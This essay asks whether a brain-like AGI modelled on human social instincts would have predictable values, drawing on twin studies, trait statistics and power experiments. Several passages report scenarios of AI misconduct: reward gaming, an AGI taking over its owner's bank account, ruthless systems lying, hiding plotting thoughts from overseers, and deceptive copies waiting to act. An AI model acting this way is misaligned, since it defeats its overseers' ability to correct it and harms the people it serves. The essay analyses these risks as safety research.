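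A similar exchange followed *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, an essay that proposes studying the brain processes behind kindness. A critic said the idea amounts to leaving the hard part to people we trust without knowing why we trust them. The author replied that researchers should try to find out why.

### What could we predict?

We could try to predict the range a humanlike AGI's values would fall in, the ways it might go wrong, and which values it would actually have.

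Variation in human values does little to weaken predictions about the range of values a humanlike AGI might have. Bostrom asks us to imagine a space of all possible minds, where human minds form a small and fairly tight cluster. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but they are close together in that space. The surveys that found people in most countries ranking kindness to those near them above power also suggest that human wants have much in common. If an AGI had human drives, we could reasonably expect it to care about company, fairness or its reputation, and not about counting grains of sand.

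The range of human values is narrow only compared with everything else that is possible. Temperatures vary little across the places where people live compared with the difference between deep space and the centre of the Sun, yet a few hours at 45 degrees can kill someone who would be comfortable at 20. Similarly, the difference between a prison guard who smuggles in food and one who enjoys beating prisoners is tiny compared with the range of possible minds, but it matters enormously to the prisoners.

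Human variety also helps us predict how a humanlike AGI might fail. Billions of people have lived in very different circumstances, so historians and psychologists have seen even rare failures many times. People learn to see neighbours as enemies, believe whatever excuses them, and grow arrogant when nobody can contradict them. Developers could test an AGI for each of these tendencies.

Byrnes's work on AGI shows how such a list helps and what it can miss. He worries that an AGI with human sympathy might extend it to too few beings or too many. It might come to feel as little for people as people feel for bacteria, or it might care about the welfare of teddy bears and spend resources on them that people need. Both mistakes have familiar human versions. But Byrnes also thinks that an extremely capable AGI with Sympathy Reward and nothing to balance it might strap everyone to tables and give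 them heroin to make them feel pleasure. Many people have strong sympathy, but none has had the power to do this to everyone, so we could not have learned of this failure by watching them.

The engineer Ali Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, expects failures whatever developers do. He thinks we should ask no more of AGI than of well-behaved people and trained animals. By "bounded alignment" he means that almost everyone an agent deals with or affects finds its behaviour acceptable almost all the time, though not necessarily ideal. He argues that a useful AGI, even a robot nursing attendant, would need to act without constant instruction, invent its own plans and keep learning, and that these abilities would also let it deceive, disobey and do harm. He also expects its values to emerge from interacting with a complicated world, and to change as it learns.

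*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a later chapter by Jilk and his three colleagues, lists "motivation drift" and "representation drift" among the sources of such changes. Representation drift can happen when the concepts in a goal change meaning. For example, a man who resolves at twenty to defend freedom may still be defending it at sixty, but by then he may take freedom to mean low taxes. People expect this kind of change in friends they have known for decades, but they can rarely predict its direction.

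### How much would a twin tell us?

Predicting one individual's values is much harder. Identical twins help show how hard it is, because they have far more in common with each other than an AGI would have with any person.

Suppose that we have measured a trait in one twin, Anna, and want to predict it in her sister Beth. We express both scores as standard deviations above or below the population average. If identical twins correlate at *r*, the best simple prediction for Beth is *r* times Anna's score. This accounts for a share *r*² of the variance in the trait, which leaves 1 − *r*². The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the spread that remains around our prediction is

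√(1 − *r*²)

of the spread in the whole population. With *r* = 0.5, this is √0.75, or about 0.87. After we have learned everything that Anna's score can tell us, Beth's score is still 87 per cent as uncertain as a stranger's.

The table applies the formula to four of the average correlations that Polderman and colleagues found when they pooled the twin studies.

| Traits | Correlation between identical twins | Spread that remains once we know one twin |
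|---|---|---|
| Conduct disorders | 0.66 | 75% |
| All traits | 0.64 | 77% |
| Social values | 0.49 | 87% |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 88% |

A correlation of 0.5 removes much less than half of the spread; halving it would take a correlation of 0.87. Part of the remaining spread is survey noise. If people's scores correlate at 0.80 when they retake a test, a measured twin correlation of 0.5 implies a true correlation of about 0.63 (0.5 ÷ 0.80), which still leaves 78 per cent of the spread.

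Knowing how kind Anna is helps more with ruling out extremes for her twin, Beth. Suppose that kindness follows a bell curve, twins correlate at 0.5, and Anna is two standard deviations kinder than average. We should expect Beth to be one standard deviation kinder than average, with about one chance in eight that she is less kind than most people. The chance that she is at least two standard deviations *less* kind than average is only about one in 3,800, compared with about one in 44 for a stranger and about one in 96 for Beth if Anna were average. These numbers depend on the bell curve, and real tails may be fatter.

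The first brain-like AGI will have no counterpart to Anna. Its developers may know that it has a humanlike design, but that does not narrow their prediction of its values, because the spread of human values already describes people who all share a human design. If they knew nothing else, they would have to use 100 per cent of that spread.

### Two arguments for safety

Byrnes describes two kinds of argument that a social-instinct AGI would do what we want. One is easy and reliable, and the other is hard and fraught.

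If an AGI were inside the human distribution in every respect, everything we have observed about people would apply to it too, and nobody would need to understand why. Byrnes does not think anyone will be able to use this easy argument, because developers are unlikely to copy the human drives perfectly and an AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community.

Even if an AGI were human in every respect, we could infer only that its chance of being trustworthy is about the same as that of a person chosen at random, and people include torturers. A life insurer with a million customers can use the odds of death to predict almost exactly how many will die next year, without knowing which ones. Building one AGI is more like insuring a single customer, where the company could calculate the same odds and still be ruined.

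The odds that a person would behave well with an AGI's abilities are also unknown, because no one has ever had those abilities. The figure could be 50, 95 or 99.9 per cent. Even at 95 per cent, a person drawn at random would be dangerous one time in 20, a risk nobody would accept when boarding an aircraft. A strong conclusion would require assuming that the AGI resembles trustworthy people in every respect, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

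How much this matters depends on what the system can do. Employers hire strangers on little more than a population forecast, but they also have references, contracts and the police, and a bad bookkeeper can do only limited damage. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that even humanlike motives with minor flaws could be a serious problem in a system that pursues long-term goals extremely hard. But he argues that developers don't have to build such systems, and he worries less about AIs of intermediate ability. A population forecast might therefore be good enough for a limited AGI under close supervision, but not for one that nobody could stop.

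The hard argument uses a theory of how social instincts and life experience combine to form a person's moral intuitions. Developers could use it to work out which drives and experiences produce which values, and design an AGI accordingly. The AGI could differ from people in many ways, provided the theory covered the differences. Byrnes describes this theory as a whole textbook that nobody has written yet. He expects researchers could also gather evidence by examining an AGI's internal workings and testing it in a closed environment, but doubts this evidence would be enough on its own.

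Twins with the same genes and the same home still turn out differently, but this doesn't refute the hard argument, because developers don't need to predict everything about an AGI. A theory of its values only has to narrow the variation in traits that could lead to disaster. An engineer can't predict how each gust of wind will move a bridge, but can show that no likely gust will bring it down. Similarly, a theory of values could leave open whether an AGI would prefer chess or gardening, and still show that none of its likely upbringings would make it enjoy cruelty.

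### The best case for a humanlike design

Defenders of humanlike design would do best to argue that human variety lets researchers study what values depend on, rather than that a humanlike design is enough to make an AGI's values predictable. If all people were equally kind, studying them would show that kindness can exist but not what it depends on. Because people differ, researchers can look for the cause by comparing kidney donors with other adults, adopted children with those who stayed in institutions, and identical twins with fraternal ones. They could make no such comparisons for a drive that no animal has ever had until somebody built an AGI with it.

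This is a good reason to study people, but such research has so far produced little that a programmer could use. Nobody has directly measured the strength of a social drive. Copying human drives unedited could also be worse than leaving them out, because a machine with a human capacity for spite might want people to suffer, while a machine indifferent to people would not.

The defence is strongest if a few settings account for most of the dangerous differences between people, because developers could then concentrate on getting those settings right. The kidney donors, whose generosity fell off more slowly with social distance, offer some hope that this is the case. If the differences come instead from many small accidents, as Turkheimer feared, the theory would be much harder to write, and developers would depend more on repeating a machine's early life exactly.

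## Would an engineered brain-like AGI fall near the median, in a tail, or outside the human range?

An engineered brain-like AGI would almost certainly fall outside the human range in some respects. Its position on the traits that matter most to us, such as how much it cared about people, would depend mainly on its reward function. Its developers could leave out the human social instincts, copy them imperfectly or copy them faithfully, and only a faithful copy would make its values a draw from the human distribution.

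### No social instincts

Byrnes expects developers to leave the social instincts out unless somebody works out how to put them in. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far better than people at nearly everything, would then be a "ruthless sociopath". By this he means a system that lies, cheats and steals whenever it gains by doing so, and does not care who lives or dies, including its own programmers.

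His first premise is that extraordinary success needs an explanation. Almost nothing can found a company and run it for years. A program that picks its actions at random can't, for example. If an AI does it, some process must be finding the rare actions that work.

Byrnes then claims that only two such processes could work in practice. One is consequentialism, which here means having desires about the future and searching for actions that will fulfil them. The other is imitation, in which a system learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it. (He thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, which is why he does not expect them to be ruthless by default.)

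His third premise is that a brain-like AGI would rely on consequentialism rather than direct imitation. People do not imitate directly, because hearing a word involves sounds, saying it involves moving the larynx, and the brain has no simple way to convert one into the other. Byrnes also doubts that imitation could take a system far beyond the people it imitates. Our ancestors had no examples of writing or chemistry to copy, and invented both by wanting things and trying ways to get them.

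The fourth premise is that consequentialist algorithms are ruthless unless programmers go out of their way to prevent it, because such algorithms look for whatever works. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a search for the surest way to make the human happy, which might be forcibly drugging them. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes says that people who built such systems before language models became dominant know this from experience. In one example from a collection DeepMind published in 2020, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for raising the underside of the red block. The robot flipped the red block over instead.

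The last premise is that nobody knows how to prevent this in a powerful AGI. Evolved social instincts mostly prevent it in people. An AGI without an equivalent would have nothing to make it care about anybody.

The second premise is the easiest to doubt. When a reader asked how Byrnes knew that there were only two processes, he replied that if another one could plausibly lead to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. But Byrnes also believes that researchers have failed for decades to discover how the human cortex learns, so they could have missed a third process too.

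Another reader challenged the fourth premise, arguing that a planning system maximises its own evaluation of the futures it imagines rather than anything in the world directly. That evaluation could have become attached to loyalty or keeping promises, which would make the system consequentialist but not ruthless, like most people. The same reader admitted that a hard enough search might find plans that score well on "loyalty" without being loyal. Byrnes is trying to find out how to produce the right attachments, which he thinks won't appear without deliberate work. His argument is therefore best read as a prediction about what happens if developers take the obvious approach.

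### How it would differ from a human psychopath

Calling this system a "sociopath" makes it sound more human than it would be. A human psychopath may lack sympathy, but he still gets hungry, tired and bored. He may like music, sex, his dog and being admired. He stops wanting most of these things once he has had enough. He also needs other people to grow his food and treat his illnesses.

Byrnes imagines a developer called Alice who gives her AGI curiosity and a reward whenever her bank balance goes up. That reward need not fade as the balance grows, so the AGI might never have enough money. Jacob Cannell, who is much more hopeful about humanlike AGI, agreed with Byrnes that Alice's design would be disastrous, because once the system was more capable than people, its best move would be to take control of the account, leaving Alice irrelevant at best.

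An AGI like Alice's could be more dangerous than a psychopath in some ways but also less cruel. Many psychopathic people are reckless, which helps the police catch them, while the AGI could wait years for the right moment to act. But it would have no drive that made suffering enjoyable. It would be largely indifferent to people and would harm them when they were in the way of its goals.

On sympathy alone, such a system would be level with the most callous people who have ever lived. Its goals would be harder to place, because human goals vary enormously. Byrnes mentions someone trying to set a world record for sitting in ice water, and concedes that this variety makes "unlike any human" a less clear-cut claim than it sounds. Still, he thinks an AGI could come to want as many solar cells as possible in all the space it could ever reach, and none of the 100 billion or so people in history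 seems to have wanted anything like that.

### An imperfect copy

Even if developers instead try to install the human social instincts, Byrnes expects the AGI to be far outside the human distribution in at least some respects.

He doubts that neuroscientists will ever fully work out the social circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks a more realistic hope is to understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry that produces 80 per cent of our social intuitions and behaviour. But a mind with 80 per cent of our intuitions might not be 80 per cent as safe as a person, because a small missing part can change how the rest work.

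Byrnes thinks the brainstem has several overlapping detectors for other people, which respond to faces, speech, smell and touch. Even in humans the results are inconsistent, since someone can love a pet as one of the family and also run a factory farm. If developers copied Sympathy Reward perfectly but got the detectors slightly wrong, an AGI might feel deep sympathy for other AGIs and none for humans. Byrnes says he has no idea how such a system would classify people, and thinks nobody could know in advance.

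A system without a nose or skin could not use some of these detectors. It also would not spend years as a small, helpless child among others of about its own strength. Byrnes thinks a nice human may only be able to develop in a human body, in a human community, at human speed, and that giving an AI all this is not feasible in practice. Speed may matter because children learn what others think of them from thousands of small reactions. If an AGI thought a hundred times faster than we do, waiting one minute for a reply would feel like waiting an hour and forty minutes. An AGI could also edit its own code, which is much easier than editing a brain, and so lock in its early desires before it outgrew them.

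Developers could also give an AGI ten times as many simulated neurons as a human skull can hold. Byrnes does not know whether this would change its motives. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people, and he would hesitate to extend even a firm human pattern far beyond the human range.

An AGI might also not stay near human ability for long. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that getting from the first brain-like system that seems impressive to superintelligence will take somewhere between zero and 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, AI systems do the equivalent of millions of person-years of research to make the same progress. Byrnes admits that his view is unusual, and if he is wrong, developers could have years to study an AGI of roughly human ability before what they learned went out of date.

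Being outside the human range is not bad in itself. An AGI that never got tired would be outside it, as would one whose developers deliberately gave it more sympathy than any human has. With an imperfect copy, though, nobody could predict which way the errors would push it. A missing circuit might weaken the AGI's concern for us or remove whatever normally keeps such concern within limits in humans.

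### A faithful copy

If neuroscientists understood every circuit, and an AGI with all the human drives grew up in a family, in a lifelike body, over 18 years, its values would be a draw from the human distribution. Few people expect this to happen soon, if ever, but it is the most that copying humans could achieve.

Even then, developers would have to decide whose drives to copy, because drives differ in strength from person to person. They could copy the drives of one admirable person, but if the AGI resembled that person only as much as identical twins resemble each other in personality, nearly nine tenths of the usual human spread would remain. Or they could measure many people and use the average strength of each drive. But if Byrnes is right that inherited tendencies work in combination, a mind with average settings might not have an average character, and perhaps nobody has ever had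 that exact combination.

The copy would also stay within the human range only as long as its owners did not modify it. A company that had spent billions on a machine with the abilities of one ordinary adult would have a strong reason to make it faster or larger.

### Why Cannell expects something closer to us

Cannell expects an AGI's values to fall mostly within the human range because it would learn from the record of human life. He also thinks there is less to copy than Byrnes does. Byrnes attributes status-seeking, guilt, revenge and a sense of fairness to innate reactions that evolved for social life. Cannell accepts that anger and altruism are partly innate but thinks most of the rest follows from a few simple ingredients. He traces status-seeking to empowerment, guilt to regret that comes from empathy, and revenge to ordinary planning by an angry person. An AGI would not need the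 anger. If he is right, developers would have one essential thing to copy, altruism, instead of dozens.

Byrnes replied that people seek revenge because they intensely want it, not because they have worked out that it benefits them. Some give up everything else they want to get it. He also finds it suspicious that these feelings suit life in small groups of hunter-gatherers so well. This is a good argument that something about revenge is inborn, but it doesn't show that revenge has its own circuit, because Cannell's inborn anger could make the desire so intense.

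Cannell also expects strong economic pressure to build AGIs that share human values, at least for products that deal with customers. Nobody would want to buy a household robot that was indifferent to the household. Byrnes agreed that companies would probably try, but said they might not succeed.

Cannell himself has described several ways an attempt to make an AGI altruistic could fail. He thinks the altruism system is probably more fragile than the system for curiosity and empowerment, and may be hard to scale up correctly even for researchers who try. In an earlier discussion, he said he knew of no realistic proposal for building altruism into an AGI based on machine learning. The altruistic part might not work, or it might lose its importance later. The AGI's circle of empathy might also be too small. If it cared only about its creator, it might behave oddly once the creator died.

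The problem of scale can arise even if the AGI's reward function doesn't change. Suppose it gets 5 units of reward from helping a friend and 1 unit from each additional person it can influence. It will help the friend if neglecting them would let it influence only three more people, but not once neglecting them would let it influence a million more.

Cannell calls curiosity and empowerment completely unsafe without other drives to balance them, and he suspects that most attempts to give a powerful AGI some other goal would produce one that simply seeks power. The AGI he expects when developers fail is much like the ruthless one Byrnes describes. The two disagree mostly about how hard altruism is to copy, and so about how often developers would fail.

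### What competition would select

Economic pressure also works against kindness. Customers want a machine that is kind to them, but its owner may not want it to be kind to rivals, suppliers or the people on the other side of a lawsuit. An AGI that refused to press a struggling supplier for lower prices would cost its owner money. Byrnes expects that in a world with many AGIs, competition would push people to replace generous social-instinct AGIs with selfish, ruthlessly competitive ones, and to loosen their control over supervised AGIs because supervision slows the work. He thinks tens of thousands of groups will be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known, so one careful company could not set the standard for everybody else.

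Some readers of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought that competition could favour kindness over ruthlessness. One argued that it did so in human evolution. Evolution could have made everyone a sociopath, since it made some, but people preferred allies and partners who seemed to care about them. Seeming to care is hardest for people who don't, because others are good at spotting false friends and pretending takes effort. The reader suggested that similar selection would make AIs kind too, especially if their overseers could look inside them.

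Byrnes answered that keeping two stories straight is easy, since people do it whenever they discuss a television show's plot and then its actors. Most people find lying tiring because it upsets them, but it doesn't upset a sociopath. A ruthless AGI could notice which kind acts brought an advantage and copy them while someone was watching. If overseers inspected its thoughts and found it plotting, deleting it and repeating the same training would produce another system that plots. Training it to stop having such thoughts might teach it to hide them.

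Byrnes concedes that human history poses a challenge to his view. By his reasoning, a ruthless person who aimed only to have many grandchildren should have more of them than a loving parent, since the ruthless person could copy everything useful that the parent did. Yet humans evolved to love. Byrnes suggests that evolution had no way to build such an aim into a brain, and that people plan too poorly to benefit from ruthlessness. A superintelligent AGI would plan much better, and its programmers would normally write its reward function, without selection for seeming nice.

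Another reader suggested that humans and other AIs might recognise ruthless AIs and refuse to deal with them, so that the ruthless ones would do a lot of damage without gaining control. Byrnes replied that he expects every superintelligence to be ruthless, which would leave no kind majority to refuse them. But he agreed that the outcome could change if AIs could read one another's minds. Competition rewards real kindness only where others can tell it from a good imitation, so the reader's suggestion depends on how well anyone can inspect an AGI's motives.

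### Ordinary on every trait, strange overall

An AGI could also fall outside the human range even if none of its traits looked unusual on its own. About 10 per cent of people are within one standard deviation of the average on every trait if there are six independent traits, and only about 2 per cent if there are 10.

To compare people on many traits at once, we can measure each trait in standard deviations from the average and combine the results as we would the sides of a right-angled triangle:

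*d* = √(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*ₙ²)

Each squared term averages 1 across the population, so a typical person is about √*n* from the average on *n* traits. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (Vowels, 2022) shows that as the number of traits grows, people gather in a thin shell about that far from the average. With 100 traits, just over 84 per cent of people are between 9 and 11 units from the average, and only about 0.2 per cent are within 8.

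If an AGI were exactly two standard deviations from the human average on every trait, no single score would be alarming, because about one person in 22 is at least that far from average on any given trait. The table assumes that the traits are independent and follow bell curves.

| Number of traits | People within one SD on all of them | Typical distance from the average | Distance of an AGI two SDs off on each | People at least that far out |
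|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 in 22 |
| 5 | 15% | 2.2 | 4.5 | 1 in 800 |
| 10 | 2% | 3.2 | 6.3 | 1 in 59,000 |
| 20 | 0.05% | 4.5 | 8.9 | 1 in 255 million |

With 20 traits, the AGI is at a distance of 8.9, twice as far from the average as a typical person. Only about 30 people alive today would be that far out, and probably none of them would have the same combination of traits. Developers who tested the AGI one trait at a time would find that some people score like it on each one, and would miss how unusual the combination is.

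In a well-known real example, Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, searched 4,063 United States Air Force flying personnel for men who were about average on ten dimensions useful in designing clothes. He counted a man as average on a dimension if he was within roughly 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a much narrower band than the one in the table. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height, and 302 of those also had an average chest. The other eight measurements reduced the number to 143, 73, 28, 12, 6, 3, 2 and finally 0. Daniels checked 100 further measurements of one of the last two men, and 38 were outside the middle 40 per cent of the group.

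In *Are You Normal?*, a chapter of *Probably Overthinking It*, Allen Downey repeated the exercise with 4,086 men from a more recent military survey, and again nobody passed all ten tests. He then applied it to personality, which is closer to values. Of 873,173 people who completed an online questionnaire, 926, or about one in a thousand, were near the average on all of the "Big Five" traits: extroversion, emotional stability, conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness.

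### When traits go together

Human traits are correlated, so all-round average people are more common than they would be if traits were independent, though they are still rare. If Daniels's measurements had been unrelated, about 6 men would have passed the first five tests, but 28 did, because a man of average height is more likely to have arms of average length. Similarly, if personality traits were unrelated, Downey would have been left with about 500 people instead of 926.

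It also affects how strange an unusual mind is. A measure called the Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account. For two traits with correlation *r*, it is

*D* = √[(*x*² − 2*rxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *r*²)]

If sympathy and generosity correlate at 0.5, someone two standard deviations above average on both is at a Mahalanobis distance of 2.3 from the average, compared with 2.8 if the traits were unrelated. Someone two standard deviations above average in sympathy and two below in generosity is at a distance of 4. People who feel that much sympathy but give so little are rare.

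Human traits correlate because of the genes, homes and life stories that people have in common, and programmers who write an AGI's drives one at a time might not reproduce those correlations. If every pair of the 20 traits correlates at 0.3, an AGI that is two standard deviations above average on ten traits and two below on the other ten would be 10.7 units away, even further out than before. With the same correlations, an AGI that is two above on all 20 would be only 3.5 units away, closer than a typical person. Yet its average score across the 20 traits would be higher than that of all but about one person in 3,600, which the distance alone doesn't show.

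Human groups show how modest differences add up. Men and women differ only slightly or moderately in any one facial feature, such as nose length, but the features together put the average male and female faces about 3 units apart, and people can tell the sexes apart very accurately (Del Giudice, 2017). In *The Distance Between Mars and Venus*, Del Giudice, Booth and Irwing (2012) studied the personalities of 10,261 Americans and estimated a combined difference of 2.71 between men and women, with the two groups overlapping by about 10 per cent. Leaving out the trait that differed most reduced the distance to 1.71, so one trait can account for much of a combined difference.

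### Which answer fits which design

| Design | How much it would care about people | Its traits taken together |
|---|---|---|
| No social instincts | No more than the most callous humans | Outside the human range |
| Imperfect copy of the instincts | Unknown, with errors possible in either direction | Outside the human range in at least some respects |
| Faithful copy with a human upbringing | A random draw | Inside the human range, but not near the median on everything |

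None of these designs would be likely to produce a median mind. If values varied on 20 independent traits, even a faithful copy would have about a 61 per cent chance of being more than two standard deviations from average on at least one of them. Since it is normal for people to be in some tail, the important questions are which tail the AGI would be in and how far out.

With many traits, it is also unclear what "median" means. Suppose one person cares only about her family, another only about animals and a third only about his country. The median score on each concern is zero, so a mind built from the median of each trait would care about nothing, unlike all three of them. We could instead look for the person whose total distance from everybody else is smallest, but that depends on how we measure distance. *Individual and group differences in multivariate domains* (Del Giudice, 2023) compares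 four ways of measuring it and finds that they behave differently as the number of traits grows. The answer would also depend on which traits we included and whether we counted everyone alive or only the adults of one country.

Being close to the centre would not make an AGI safe either. An AGI could be exactly average on 19 of 20 independent traits and four standard deviations above average on the other, enjoyment of cruelty. It would enjoy cruelty more than all but about one person in 32,000. Yet across all 20 traits it would be 4 standard deviations from the average, which is closer than a typical person.

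## Why is one copied mind riskier than a population of different ones?

Suppose that 1 per cent of minds are dangerous, and that a town has 1,000 residents whose characters are independent of one another. About 10 of them will be dangerous, and the number will be between 4 and 16 about 96 per cent of the time. The other 990 or so can notice, lock their doors and call the police. Now suppose that a company builds one mind by a process that goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, then runs 1,000 copies of it. The average number of dangerous minds is still 10, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none of the copies is dangerous and a 1 per cent chance that all of them are.

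Most real cases would be somewhere between these two. Suppose there are *N* minds, each with a chance *p* of being dangerous, and that *ρ* is the correlation between whether one mind is dangerous and whether another is. The standard deviation of the number of dangerous minds is

√(*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]).

This is about 3 for independent minds (*ρ* = 0) and about 100 for exact copies (*ρ* = 1). A correlation of only 0.01 raises it from 3 to 10, so minds don't have to be copies for their failures to cluster.

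Variety makes it more likely that somebody is dangerous, but much less likely that most are.

| Arrangement | Average number dangerous | Chance that at least one is | Chance that most are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent minds | 10 | Over 99.99% | Practically zero |
| Five independent designs, 200 copies of each | 10 | 4.9% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| One mind, 1,000 copies | 10 | 1% | 1% |

Which arrangement is safest depends on whether the good minds can stop the bad ones. If any single mind could release a deadly virus before the others could respond, copying one mind would be safest, because it gives the lowest chance that anybody is dangerous. In human societies, decent people have mostly been able to stop dangerous ones. A murderer can kill several neighbours but not the whole town, so it is better to have ten murderers among 990 decent people than to risk having 1,000 murderers.

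Variety also helps only if most of the minds are good. Byrnes expects any brain-like AGI without social instincts to be ruthless, and a population of ruthless AGIs would not protect anyone, even if they differed in other ways.

### Why copies guard one another badly

People can check one another partly because they have different failings. A treasurer who is tempted to steal may have an auditor who is not. If the auditor were a copy of the treasurer, both would be tempted, and they would probably justify the theft in the same way.

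Copies would also be poor at catching honest mistakes. If each reviewer misses one serious flaw in ten, three independent reviewers will all miss the same flaw one time in 1,000. But three copies with the same blind spots will all miss it one time in ten, no better than a single reviewer.

Separately built systems can share blind spots too. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. These were errors on exam questions, not failures of character, but they show that models from different developers are not necessarily independent.

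Copies would also be vulnerable to the same attack. In the 1840s, many of Ireland's poor lived on one variety of potato, the Lumper. Farmers grew it from pieces of earlier potatoes, so the plants were nearly identical genetically, and a mould that could kill one could kill nearly all of them. Similarly, anyone who found an argument that persuaded one copy of an AGI to misbehave could use it on every other copy.

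In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by whole brain emulations. He expects employers to copy the most productive workers so many times that most emulations would descend from perhaps a thousand people or fewer. Copies of one person would form a clan whose members trusted one another more than outsiders and acted together in business and politics. Having many clans would give this world some variety, but employers would have chosen their members for productivity. If one clan did most of the work in an industry, the faults of the person it was copied from would affect the whole industry.

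Copies of an AGI that keeps learning would not stay identical. One that worked in a hospital and one that worked in an arms factory could grow apart, as twins do. But the copies would start with the same settled character and memories, whereas twins start with little more than the same genes. The copies would probably stay alike for longer than twins, and nobody would have chosen how they came to differ.

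### How alike would AGIs be?

Some AI safety researchers have argued since 2020 that advanced AI systems will probably be about equally trustworthy or untrustworthy. If training a system takes far more computing power than running it, whoever trains the first one will have enough to run many copies. Most other organisations would find it cheaper to license that system than to train their own. A government unwilling to depend on a foreign system would probably follow the recipe that had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. And if developers used the first system to help build later ones, its faults might carry over.

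Weapons give some support to this. Rival air forces usually fly similar-looking fighter planes, because a much worse design does not stay in service for long.

If AGIs were this similar, people could not count on good AGIs to defend them against bad ones. Developers might also get less warning. A deceptive AGI whose rivals had different goals might have to act early, before a rival got ahead of it or its developers replaced it. If its rivals and its replacement all shared its goals, it could wait until success was nearly certain.

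Critics answer that the same learning algorithm can produce quite different systems when developers train it for different jobs. They also doubt that similar minds would cooperate so easily. Two identical selfish agents would want the same resources for themselves, and humans fight wars despite sharing a brain design. An AGI that deceives clumsily might be caught no matter how many copies of it exist. As long as nobody knows how to make an AGI trustworthy, developers have a reason to try many different methods, although they would probably copy the first one that seemed to work.

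Copying an AGI design is very different from copying a finished mind. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes humanity as 8 billion copies of basically one brain design, and expects one AGI design to be able to do any job in the same way. But those 8 billion people differ because each brain learned separately. If a company trained 1,000 AGIs from scratch on one design, it would get 1,000 draws from the values that design can produce, though the draws would be correlated because all the AGIs would have the same reward function. If it trained one AGI and copied it, it would get a single draw.

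Byrnes guesses that training a brain-like AGI of human ability might take only about one gaming graphics card. If so, companies could afford to train many AGIs separately, and cost would be a much weaker reason to copy one. But they might still prefer to copy an AGI that had already learned the work, just as an employer would rather hire an experienced engineer than send a child to school.

### What people do when they get more power

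Experimenters can't observe a person with as much power as a superintelligent AGI might have, but they can give volunteers a little power and see what they do.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, did this with variants of the dictator game. They treated the player who divides the money as a leader and the others as followers, and described the leader's choice with a formula:

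*U* = *L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *U* is how satisfied the leader ends up, *L* is the money they start with, *x* is how far they favour themselves, and *l* is what they gain from each unit of *x*. The social norm allows *x* to go as high as *n*. Each unit beyond that lowers *U* by *c*(*p*), the guilt or discomfort the leader feels, which depends on their power, *p*. A leader who gains 5 from each unit but loses 6 to guilt will stop at the norm. If power reduces the guilt to 4, the same leader will take as much as they can. Bendahan and colleagues therefore predicted that power would make leaders more selfish.

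In their first experiment, they randomly appointed 162 of 478 Swiss business-school students as leaders, some with one follower and others with three. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders also had a fourth option that gave them 150 more points and cost their followers 180. The selfish options always took more from followers than they gave the leader.

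| The leader's situation | Estimated chance of a selfish choice |
|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% |
| One follower, four options | 59% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% |

The second experiment tested whether people would break a rule they had endorsed. Bendahan and colleagues asked the students which option a responsible leader should choose, before anyone knew who would lead. Only about 3 per cent picked the selfish one, and everyone learned this. The leaders then played three stages of five rounds each. Each leader began with one follower, but 72 of the 168, chosen at random, got two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish option in the third.

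Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47 per cent of those whose power stayed low never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those who gained power. The chance that a leader who gained power would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose over time from 20 to 25 and then 39 per cent, but it stayed at about 14 per cent for those whose power stayed low.

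Leaders who scored higher for honesty on a personality questionnaire were less selfish at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. If this is true of AGIs, developers who saw a weak system behave well could be less sure than they might hope that it would still behave well once it was strong.

Some of these results have a simpler explanation. When a leader had three followers, the selfish option cost each of them a third as much as it cost a single follower, so it may have looked less cruel. The extra option also paid three times as much as the ordinary selfish one. Someone who turns down 50 points and accepts 150 may just have been offered more, without any change in character. The experiment shows that these situations made people act more selfishly, but Bendahan and colleagues did not measure guilt, so it does not show that having power made people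 feel less of it.

### Does power change people or reveal them?

Random appointment rules out one common explanation of why powerful people behave badly, which is that bad people seek power. That explanation may matter a great deal in ordinary life. *Cheating at the Top* gave people chances to cheat for personal gain, and compared the effects of having power with those of having a dominant (forceful and assertive) personality. Dominance explained dishonesty more consistently than power did. Since dominant people often end up in charge, an office could be full of dishonest managers because of who applied for the job.

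Power may also make people freer to act on what they already want. Bendahan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which power made people more self-interested mainly if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves, or if they treated relationships as exchanges of favours. Their own result on honesty does not fit this pattern, so it is unclear which good traits, if any, persist when people gain power.

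Testosterone may be one trait that affects how people respond to power. Bendahan and colleagues found that the leaders who became most selfish as they gained power were those with more testosterone in their saliva. Mead (2018) suggested that narcissism links power to corruption, so power should increase narcissism most in people with high testosterone. But *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, a large study of young adults, found that testosterone in people's hair did not predict how much they shared in a dictator game or contributed to a public-goods game. Participants in that study weren't given extra power, so the result doesn't directly contradict Bendahan and colleagues, but it suggests testosterone is a poor general marker of selfishness.

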